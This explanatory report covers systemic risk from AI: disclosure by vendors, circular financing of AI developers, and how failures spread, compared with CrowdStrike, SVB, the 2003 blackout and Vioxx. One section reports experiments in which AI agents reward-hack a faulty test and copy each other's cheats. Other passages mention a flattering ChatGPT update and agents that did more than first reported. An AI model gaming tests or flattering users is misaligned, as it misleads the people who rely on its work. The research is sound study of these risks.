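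Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim extracts from its agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, and withheld some figures. Vendor A in the insurance example might hide the name of the model it uses for fear that customers would go straight to the provider. A regulator could receive that name in confidence, which would protect the vendor from rivals but would not help the insurer choose a standby.

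Privacy limits what providers can share about how their models are used, because their logs may contain patients' records or a law firm's contracts. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the logs, but it hardly applies to a count of how many hospitals use each model.

Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage, because a provider that publishes 19 cases looks worse than one that publishes none, even if its models behave no worse. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so a rival's failure to publish cases is not evidence that it has had none.

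Voluntary disclosure has still revealed a good deal, including incidents that no American law required OpenAI to publish, but the company decides what to leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that their agents had done more than the companies first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

### Disclosure that someone can act on

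*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven dimensions on which such systems can differ, including their policy goal and who submits the reports. If the goal is to reduce systemic risk, a disclosure is useful when it helps the recipient prepare for or contain a shared failure.

The most useful disclosure would probably be a list of what each product depends on, including the model, its version and the cloud it runs in. The insurer could use it to choose a backup with different dependencies. A regulator could combine the lists to find the models that most hospitals or banks share, provided that everyone used the same names. A regulator couldn't tell whether two products share a model if one vendor names it and the other writes only "proprietary AI engine".

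Prompt notice to affected organisations comes next, and it has to go to someone who will read it, as the Medicare email showed. Advance notice of model changes would let customers repeat their tests, and publishing the cause of each large outage would show them which suppliers fail together. For internal models, a confidential report to an authority with the expertise to investigate would be more useful than a public summary that leaves out the important details.

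Other documents would add little. An annual uptime figure does not show whether two services were down at the same time. A hospital would do nothing differently after reading a general statement of safety principles or a vendor's assurance copied into a thousand contracts. More reports can even slow detection if staff have to search thousands of trivial ones to find the six that matter.

A complete list of dependencies would also help an attacker by identifying the model whose failure would do the most damage. That risk is a reason to give each customer only the entries for its own products and to keep the combined list with a regulator. Knowing about a dependency also does not create an alternative to it. If every good claims product ran on the same model, the insurer might stay with vendor A, but it would know not to pay for vendor B and to keep the staff who can process claims by hand.

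## Could the financial failure of an AI company spread to others?

An AI company can also fail financially, even if its models work perfectly, when it has promised to pay more for computing power than its customers bring in. Chipmakers, cloud companies and lenders have all tied their finances to the leading developers, so a bankruptcy could spread to them through contracts, loans and shareholdings.

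### How the companies finance one another

AI developers need computing power before they have the revenue to pay for it, and their suppliers want customers who will commit to years of purchases. Suppliers therefore often fund their own customers. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the GPU rental company CoreWeave, while Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, own stakes in Anthropic, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is called circular financing when some of a supplier's money comes back to it as revenue.

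Financing a customer's purchases isn't improper in itself, and carmakers have long lent money to people who buy their cars. But investors can't tell how much the customer would have bought without the financing, as Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), points out in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Investing in customers can also inflate a supplier's profits. When Anthropic's valuation rises, Alphabet and Amazon report the gain on their stakes as income.

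Much of the borrowing is also hard to see. A large technology company can promise to rent a data centre that someone else will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the tenant does not record the lease as a liability until the building is in use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 per cent. This arrangement kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet.

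### Following one failure

An invented example with round numbers shows how a loss would travel:

1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer.
2. The developer agrees to buy $12 billion of computing power a year from a cloud company for five years.
3. The cloud company sets up a separate company to build a $50 billion data centre. The cloud company puts in $10 billion, and the separate company borrows $40 billion from insurers and bond funds on the strength of the developer's contract.
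4. The separate company spends $30 billion of this on the chipmaker's chips.

In the first year, the developer receives $4 billion from its customers. Together with the chipmaker's $10 billion, this covers its $12 billion bill and leaves $2 billion. The developer needs another $10 billion from customers or new investors to pay the second bill. Customers again pay only $4 billion, investors refuse to provide the rest, and the developer goes bankrupt.

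Its shares are now worthless. The data centre has lost its tenant and sells for $28 billion, all of which goes to the lenders.

| | Put in | Gets back | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Cloud company | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Lenders | $40 billion | $28 billion | $12 billion |
| Total | $60 billion | $28 billion | $32 billion |

The table leaves out the first year's rent and interest, and the chipmaker's profit on the chips. It also leaves out the expected orders that the chipmaker then loses, and the other data centres that lenders may then refuse to finance, including some with financially sound tenants.

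The lenders' losses depend heavily on why the developer failed. If its managers made bad decisions while demand for AI stayed strong, a rival might rent the data centre at nearly the full price. If demand fell short of expectations across the industry, many data centres would come up for sale at once. If this one sold for $15 billion, the lenders would lose $25 billion.

Guarantees also affect who bears the losses. In the original example, if the cloud company had promised to cover any shortfall on the loan and could pay, it would lose $22 billion and the lenders would lose nothing.

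### What the central banks found

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks the links created by this financing make stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies (those with good credit ratings). With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

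The Bank suggests that borrowing on this scale may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make loans more expensive for governments, households and businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

The US Federal Reserve reached a much higher share, about 31 per cent of investment-grade issuance, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports. The Fed counts a wider group of borrowers and compares them only with other non-financial companies. The three central banks' totals for what the companies owe or have promised also cover different things:

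| Central bank | Companies | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | Leases yet to start, purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | Debt and off-balance-sheet commitments | Slightly over $4 trillion |

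None of these totals is a forecast of losses. In the example above, the developer's contract would count as a $60 billion commitment, but the developer's failure cost everyone a combined $32 billion. The same data centre might also count twice, once when a developer promises to pay a cloud company and again when the cloud company promises to pay the building's owner.

The ECB's staff compared the AI boom with the years before the 2008 crisis. In December 2007, Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles it had set up. The ECB expects a slower process with AI. If earnings disappoint, technology companies' off-balance-sheet debt would gradually move onto their balance sheets and their credit ratings would suffer.

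Technology companies' earnings could grow quickly and still disappoint investors. Analysts expect earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500 to grow by around 45 per cent a year for three to five years, according to a letter from the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), to two members of the European Parliament. At that rate, earnings would triple in three years. If they only doubled, they would be a third below expectations. Lagarde named a cheaper open-source model, or a shortage of chips or electricity, as possible causes of a shortfall.

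Lagarde expects losses in the euro area to come mainly from falling share prices, because European investors still hold little AI debt. The ECB does not think the region's banks are materially exposed to a fall in AI assets, but they have strong links to investment funds and other non-banks that are. American banks have more at stake. By the Fed's count, the largest have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities, though not all of it depends on AI.

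### Can shareholders absorb the losses?

Sceptics reply that most of the losses would fall on people who chose to take the risk. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that a crash would mainly hurt institutional investors. Much of the planned spending is on data centres not yet built and chips not yet shipped, and other companies could use the existing data centres.

A share carries no promise of repayment, so a pension fund whose AI shares halve in value is poorer but has not defaulted on anything. But a lender that isn't repaid may still owe that money to its own policyholders or depositors. The sceptics' reply therefore depends on how much of the money is borrowed. In the example, debt paid for four-fifths of the data centre. If it had paid for half, the $28 billion sale would have repaid the lenders' $25 billion in full, and the cloud company's shareholders would have taken the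 whole loss.

The largest technology companies finance about half of their AI investment in credit markets, according to *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), by the IMF's Tobias Adrian. They also have profits from other businesses to repay it with. Adrian said in June that the boom did not so far look like a classic bubble, because profits kept beating forecasts and investors were still distinguishing strong companies from weak ones. Academics and investors at a New York Fed roundtable saw no sign of the layered securities that spread losses in earlier crises, according to the *Minutes of the May 15, 2026, Financial Advisory Roundtable (FAR) Meeting* (2026).

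Companies on the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets.

All this supports the sceptics for now, but the debt is growing. Adrian warned that chips may be obsolete well before the companies have repaid the loans used to buy them. If a company takes out a ten-year loan for chips that last five years, it will need income from something else to make the repayments in the second five. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier loans to data-centre developers, and they disclose less than banks do. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this limited disclosure can make a sell-off worse, because investors who don't know where the risk is have reason to sell everything.

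Leicht's point about unbuilt data centres also has a weakness, because although cancelling a contract saves the buyer money, someone else may have borrowed against it. In the example, the lenders lose money because four years of the developer's contract, worth $48 billion, disappear when the developer fails.

### Is a model developer too big to fail?

A company is too big to fail when its bankruptcy would do so much damage to others that the government would rather rescue it. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the company less interest and check it less carefully, so it can take larger risks than its rivals. The criteria that the IMF, BIS and FSB proposed for financial institutions (size, links to other firms and lack of substitutes) give a rough test of whether an AI developer is too big to fail.

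The size of the leading AI companies is mixed evidence that one's failure would spread. Anthropic and OpenAI together receive most of what companies spend on model APIs, and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in late 2025. But a valuation measures what shareholders could lose, not how much work would stop if the company failed. Leicht adds that governments rescue companies for political reasons, such as protecting jobs at American carmakers in 2008–09 or military production at Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, so protecting jobs would be a weaker reason to rescue it.

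The leading developers clearly meet the second criterion. Their suppliers own shares in them and have built data centres to serve them. Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would survive if OpenAI collapsed.

AI developers' weakest claim to being too big to fail is lack of substitutes. Customers already move between developers, and a failed developer's data centres could run a rival's models. But if investors lost faith in AI as a whole, the rivals could be short of money too. On these criteria, the sector has a stronger claim than any one developer, and it was the sector that Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, asked about in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*). Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be harder to replace than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are also much less likely to fail, because AI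 is only part of their business.

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the US government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". With a backstop, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. If lenders would charge a developer 9 per cent without a federal guarantee and 5 per cent with one, the guarantee would save the developer $400 million a year on every $10 billion it borrows, and taxpayers would take on the risk of default.

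Friar quickly withdrew the remark, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, according to Tangermann's *No Bailouts*. But a podcast released on the day of Friar's remark had OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he expected the government to become "the insurer of last resort", according to Gizmodo. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying, "If one fails, others will take its place." Hours later, Altman posted that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

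Senator Elizabeth Warren was not satisfied. In a letter to Sacks and another White House official on 18 November, she raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy to make a rescue unavoidable (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). Leicht doubts that a bailout was OpenAI's main aim, and thinks the company gains more from merely seeming too big to fail, which reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support.

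*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) rejected the comparison with banks altogether, because technology companies fail all the time. A developer has no depositors who can all demand their money overnight. But technology companies have since borrowed far more, and a company's lenders can be vulnerable even if the company is nothing like a bank. A refusal in 2025 also does not bind a government that faces a crash later. Sacks's promise is most believable for a single failure in a healthy market, which is also when a rescue would be least necessary.

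### Lost wealth and lost service

An AI company's service can continue even if a crash ruins its investors. A bankrupt developer still owns its models, and a buyer can keep running them if customers pay more than the running costs, even if nobody recovers the cost of training.

Suppose that in the example the developer spent $3 billion of its $12 billion computing bill on serving customers and $9 billion on training new models. A new owner who stopped the training would pay $3 billion for computing and collect $4 billion from customers. The computing might also get cheaper, since the data centre's buyer paid $28 billion for it instead of $50 billion. A hospital using the model might notice no change at first, but the model would gradually fall behind the frontier.

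When an AI developer fails, most of the danger comes during the handover to a new owner. A cloud company that hasn't been paid may cut off the developer's servers before a buyer appears, and the engineers who know how to fix the model may leave. The new owner may also raise prices or drop the products that make the least money. Customers would probably get more warning than they do of an outage, since a developer's finances usually deteriorate over months, but only if the developer publishes its accounts or its investors talk.

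Customers can also lose a service when its provider has not failed, as they did when a government order took two of Anthropic's models offline for eighteen days in June 2026.

### Who buys the failed company?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. He compares this to the American railway busts of the nineteenth century, when financiers took over bankrupt lines and combined them into larger systems.

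When an AI developer fails, the effect on market concentration depends on who buys it. Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, which gives a concentration index of 3,000, and the second-largest goes bankrupt. If a newcomer buys it, the index does not change. If the largest developer buys it, the index rises to 5,400, higher than if two companies split the market equally. But the largest developer may be the only bidder with enough money, staff and computing power to keep the service running without interruption. A regulator that blocks the sale could therefore cause an immediate outage, but allowing it would leave 70 per cent of the market exposed to a fault at a single company.

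Even if shareholders absorb all the losses and lenders lose nothing, an AI company's failure can leave the market more concentrated. Open-weight models might help with this problem, because customers would keep their copies. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that these models could be the useful assets left after a bust, as long as regulation supports them.

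## How does harm spread through digital systems, compared with other sectors?

A faulty software update can disable millions of computers in little more than an hour, whereas a developer's finances usually deteriorate over months. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, released such an update in July 2024. The update did not involve frontier AI, but AI providers also change their products for many customers at once, so the failure helps show how harm from AI could spread. Banking, electricity, aviation and medicine have also had large failures, but they have safeguards that slow the spread of harm, and AI services mostly lack these.

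### The faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can block malicious programs early. A serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer, not just the program that caused it.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new methods of attack skipped these stages to reach customers quickly. Even customers who had chosen to stay a version behind could receive the newest files.

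One Falcon feature contained a hidden mismatch. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's files could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months, because the early files accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look it up. On 19 July the mismatch caused a failure:

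1. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value for the 21st item. Its automatic checker approved the file, because the checker also assumed that there were 21 items.
2. Falcon tried to read an item beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.
3. At 05:27, after 78 minutes, CrowdStrike withdrew the file. Computers that connected after that were safe.
4. Computers that had already crashed stayed broken. The repair, as GeekWire describes it, was to start each machine in safe mode (a basic version of Windows) and delete the file.
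5. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was much greater than that share suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Market share can understate the systemic risk from an AI provider in the same way. For example, the failure of a model with only 1 per cent of all users would do serious harm if those users were ambulance dispatchers.

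### From common exposure to contagion

The crashes were a case of common exposure, since every organisation whose computers crashed had installed Falcon. Contagion followed when those organisations could not provide services to others that depended on them.

Delta Air Lines suffered more than its rivals. It had to restart 40,000 servers by hand, and its system for tracking crews was badly damaged, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). An airline cannot operate flights without knowing where its crews are. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United, and estimated its costs at more than $500 million. On the Monday after the Friday crash, it cancelled almost 30 per cent of its flights, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200, Fortune (2024) reports. The failure affected more than a million Delta customers,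 few of whom probably had any connection with CrowdStrike.

The companies disagree about why Delta fared so badly. Delta's chief executive said the airline relied on CrowdStrike and Microsoft far more than its competitors did, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta for failing to modernise its systems. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, the harm from a shared fault depends heavily on how quickly each customer can recover.

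Hospitals' recovery times varied widely. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet checks of whether hospitals' systems were responding, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the services whose recovery was timed, 58.1 per cent were back within six hours, but 7.8 per cent were out for more than 48. The study identified 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 as directly related to patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Some hospitals may have coped by means that could not be seen from outside, and the study did not measure injuries.

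Several of the largest American laboratory companies also had delays or could not process results. A hospital with no CrowdStrike software could therefore have had to wait for blood test results, which would be the simplest form of contagion.

Financial firms depend on one another in a similar way. A bank whose own computers are working still cannot complete a payment if the payment processor's systems have crashed. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports that some of the British firms affected also provided services to other regulated firms, which increased the disruption, but that harm to consumers was minimal. Firms that had already mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, quickly worked out what was at risk.

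### What staged release would have changed

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, and then sends it to larger groups. Suppose a company has a million customers and takes 80 minutes to find a fault and withdraw the update. If it sends the update to everyone at once, the fault reaches all of them, compared with 10,000 if it starts with 1 per cent and waits at least 80 minutes before sending it to more.

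After the July 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began releasing its attack-detection files in stages and gave customers more control over when and where they receive them. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have needed repair.

Releasing an update to a small first group of customers works well for catching crashes, which are easy to notice, but less well for catching rare errors. Suppose an update makes an AI model give a wrong answer once in every 100,000 requests, and each customer sends ten requests an hour. In 80 minutes, the first 10,000 customers send about 133,000 requests and get one or two wrong answers, which nobody is likely to connect with the update. The company would have to wait 100 hours to collect 100 wrong answers.

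Users may also like a faulty update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to prefer it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

Staging a security update leaves most customers unprotected for longer. Suppose the company with a million customers sends the update to 1 per cent of them, waits four hours, extends it to 10 per cent, and waits another four hours before sending it to the rest. Then 90,000 customers wait four hours and 900,000 wait eight, a total of 7.56 million customer-hours without the new protection. If attackers hit one unprotected customer in a million each hour, the delay produces about eight extra victims.

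Suppose one update in 1,000 has a fault that would crash every customer's machines. Staging the release would spare 990,000 customers each time that happens, or an average of 990 per update. Staging is therefore better unless an attack harms a customer more than about 130 times as much as a crash does. But if a fast-moving attack were hitting one unprotected customer in 10,000 each hour, the delay would lead to about 756 victims, and sending the update to everyone at once might be right.

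### When the provider hosts the model

CrowdStrike's file had to reach each customer's computer before it could do damage. A change to a hosted model does not have to, because customers only send requests to the model by name. The provider decides which version handles those requests, so it can change the model for everyone by redirecting the requests. It can start with 1 per cent of them, but a customer may have no way of knowing whether its own are included.

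Hosting makes a bad update easier to reverse, because the provider can send requests back to the old version without anyone having to repair customers' machines. If CrowdStrike's product had worked this way, most of the disruption might have ended at 05:27 on the first morning.

Providers also let developers request a dated version of a model, which stays the same when a newer one comes out. This protects customers against some changes but not others.

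| What happens | Does a fixed version help? |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new default model | Yes, the customer can test it before switching |
| The provider retires the fixed version | Only until the retirement date |
| A data centre or network fails | No |
| The provider changes a safety filter or the software that runs the model | Usually not |
| The fixed version already has a flaw | No, and the customer may keep the flaw for longer |
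| The model starts receiving different information | No |

A model's answers can get worse even when its version stays fixed. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks, although the company had not changed the models.

Fixed versions can still reduce the number of users exposed to a bad update at once. If 100 hospitals each test a new version and switch on different days, the first to find a fault can warn the rest. The FCA similarly suggests that financial firms consider phasing releases across groups of their own users. The benefit disappears if the provider retires the old version on a single day and all 100 hospitals wait until the last moment to switch.

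### Cheating that spreads between agents

The last row of the table matters most for AI agents that read one another's work, because an agent can change its behaviour in response to what others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded instead of doing it properly.

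Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer a test expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule to pass that test.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Both groups used the same model with the same parameters.

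Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, another AI agent reviewed the submissions and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted.

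Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 could see unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after those three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30.

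Contagion explains only part of this. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 per cent of 191 agents (about 21) cheated, but only six agents in a network could see the planted cheater. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail the same faulty test. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. The faulty test was therefore a common exposure, and cheating also spread by contagion as agents copied each other.

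None of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem cheated, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent may partly reflect which problem the agents had. Vaid's experiments that changed only what an agent saw are better evidence that exposure causes cheating.

Models also behave differently. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, supplied 16,129 of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This suggests that a mixture of models might slow the spread of cheating, but Vaid did not test a mixed network. Other research Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no provider's models can be relied on to resist copying.

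Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results suggest that cheating can spread between companies when their agents read the same code repository, but they do not measure how often this happens. They also suggest that restarting the agents is a simple remedy, since it removed most of the effect. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

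### A bank run in two days

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and had about $209 billion in assets. It had invested heavily in bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold some of its investments and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The two sums together equal about two-thirds of the bank's assets. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

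Many banks shared an exposure to rising interest rates and were hurt by them. Fear then spread to depositors at other banks. Signature Bank also failed, and First Republic customers withdrew more than $100 billion during the crisis, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*.

Deposit insurance is meant to prevent such runs, because people whose money is safe have no reason to rush to withdraw it. But it normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and Silicon Valley Bank relied on customers with much more than that. The authorities had to extend coverage to all its depositors, and the Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending facility for other banks, according to MPA's *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure*. PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why* puts the cost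 to the insurance fund at an estimated $16.1 billion.

The two-day run stemmed from problems with how the bank managed interest rate risk, which supervisors had noticed in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. They did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

### A blackout in seven minutes

On 14 August 2003 an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the failure to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. At 14:14 its alarm software stopped working, and for more than an hour the control room operators did not realise that their computers had a problem. The main server failed at 14:41. A backup took over, but it inherited the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell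 the operators.

Meanwhile, power lines were touching overgrown trees and shutting off. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines. After an overloaded line in Ohio disconnected at 16:05:57, the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

Safety equipment both spread the blackout and contained it. Relays protect a power line from damage by disconnecting it when they detect a short circuit. That afternoon many of them responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits, and each line they disconnected pushed more power on to its neighbours. The task force estimates that if those lines had stayed on, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to act. Farther away, other relays cut the failing region off from the rest of the eastern grid, which kept its power. Most of New England also kept its power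 after separating, with help from equipment that automatically cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

The relays worked as set, but their owners had set them to protect individual lines and had not coordinated the settings to protect the grid.

### Two recalls

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost height on a flight from Mexico to New Jersey, and several people were injured. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family then in service, and European regulators required the fix before the aircraft could carry passengers again. Engineers repaired most of them by reinstalling an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100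 aircraft left to fix.

A very large number of aircraft shared the fault, but the recall came after one known incident instead of hundreds. The recall led airlines to cancel flights during a busy travel weekend.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx caused harm much more slowly. It went on sale in 1999, and about 80 million people took it before the company withdrew it on 30 September 2004. A trial had found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from about 0.8 a year per 100 people on a placebo to about 1.5 per 100 on Vioxx.

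At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see one extra case about every three years, on top of the heart attacks that would have happened anyway. A million patients would have about 7,000 extra cases a year. No single doctor could have detected the harm. A trial published in 2000 did find more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen.

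| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Blackout, 2003 | Airbus A320, 2025 | Vioxx, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 78 minutes | Two days | Seven minutes, after two hours of build-up | One known incident before the recall | Five years on sale |
| Reach | 8.5 million machines worldwide | Several American banks | 50 million people in two countries | About 6,000 aircraft worldwide | About 80 million patients |
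| Time to detection | At most 78 minutes | Hours for the run, years for the weakness | Over an hour for the alarm failure | About four weeks | Years |
| Built-in brakes | No staged release for this type of file | Deposit insurance, emergency lending | Relays, automatic cuts to demand | Grounding order | Trials, withdrawal from sale |
| Reversibility | File withdrawn at once, machines repaired over days | Depositors repaid, bank lost | Power back within four days, with further cuts in Ontario | Most aircraft fixed in days | Sales stopped at once, injuries often permanent |
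| Tracing the cause | Easy, with a full account in 18 days | Fairly easy | Hard, with a final report after seven months | Fairly hard | Very hard without large trials |

### Is digital harm worse?

Digital harm spreads unusually fast for its reach. The blackout spread in less time than the CrowdStrike failure, but the grid's structure confined it to one region. The task force compares an electrical disturbance to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, which weaken with distance. A software update does not weaken this way, so CrowdStrike's file was as harmful in Sydney as in Texas, and borders and oceans did not slow its spread.

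But speed alone does not make digital systems exceptional, since electricity and banking can also fail within minutes or hours. The CrowdStrike failure also did not have the worst consequences of the five cases. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and the harm to Vioxx's victims could not be reversed the way a faulty software update can.

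Hacker and colleagues propose judging systemic harm from AI by how large it is, whether it damages a group or institution beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it may be irreversible, and whether connections let it spread unpredictably. The CrowdStrike failure caused large-scale harm that spread through other organisations, but most of it was reversible. Vioxx caused irreversible harm on a large scale, but little of it spread through connections. Ranking sectors on a single scale from safe to dangerous would hide these differences.

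Rolling back a software update does not undo what the software has already done. Suppose a bad update makes AI agents send one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account. If a million customers' agents each make three payments in the 80 minutes before the provider withdraws the update, 3,000 payments will be misdirected. The provider can restore the old model in minutes, but the customers still have to recover the money. A rollback also cannot reverse wrong doses that patients have already taken.

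Tracing the cause of a failure may also be harder with AI than it was with CrowdStrike. Every crashed computer had the same file on it, and engineers could identify the exact instruction that failed. When a model gives a wrong answer, there is no comparable file or instruction to find. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that nobody in the AI supply chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and those customers may not know the weaknesses. A fault may also arise only when products from different companies work together, so each company's own tests miss it. They conclude that reviewing decisions afterwards becomes a poor way to control risk when AI acts without human approval.

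On balance, the evidence supports a specific worry about AI, but not the general claim that digital harm is worse. The CrowdStrike fault spread quickly but was obvious, while the danger of Vioxx was hard to see but took years to reach its victims. Harm from a hosted model could be both fast and hard to see if an update slightly raised the error rate for every customer in a single day.

### The brakes that AI services lack

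For AI, the closest equivalent to deposit insurance would be a guarantee of service, such as a requirement that providers keep spare capacity to serve each other's customers in an emergency. Ordinary insurance against outages would not be equivalent, because it would compensate customers without restoring their service.

Circuit breakers stop an activity automatically when it crosses a limit. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, except near the end of the trading day. A company can build similar circuit breakers for its AI agents. If an agent may spend no more than £10,000 in any hour without human approval, a fault that lasts 80 minutes can lead it to spend at most £20,000 without approval.

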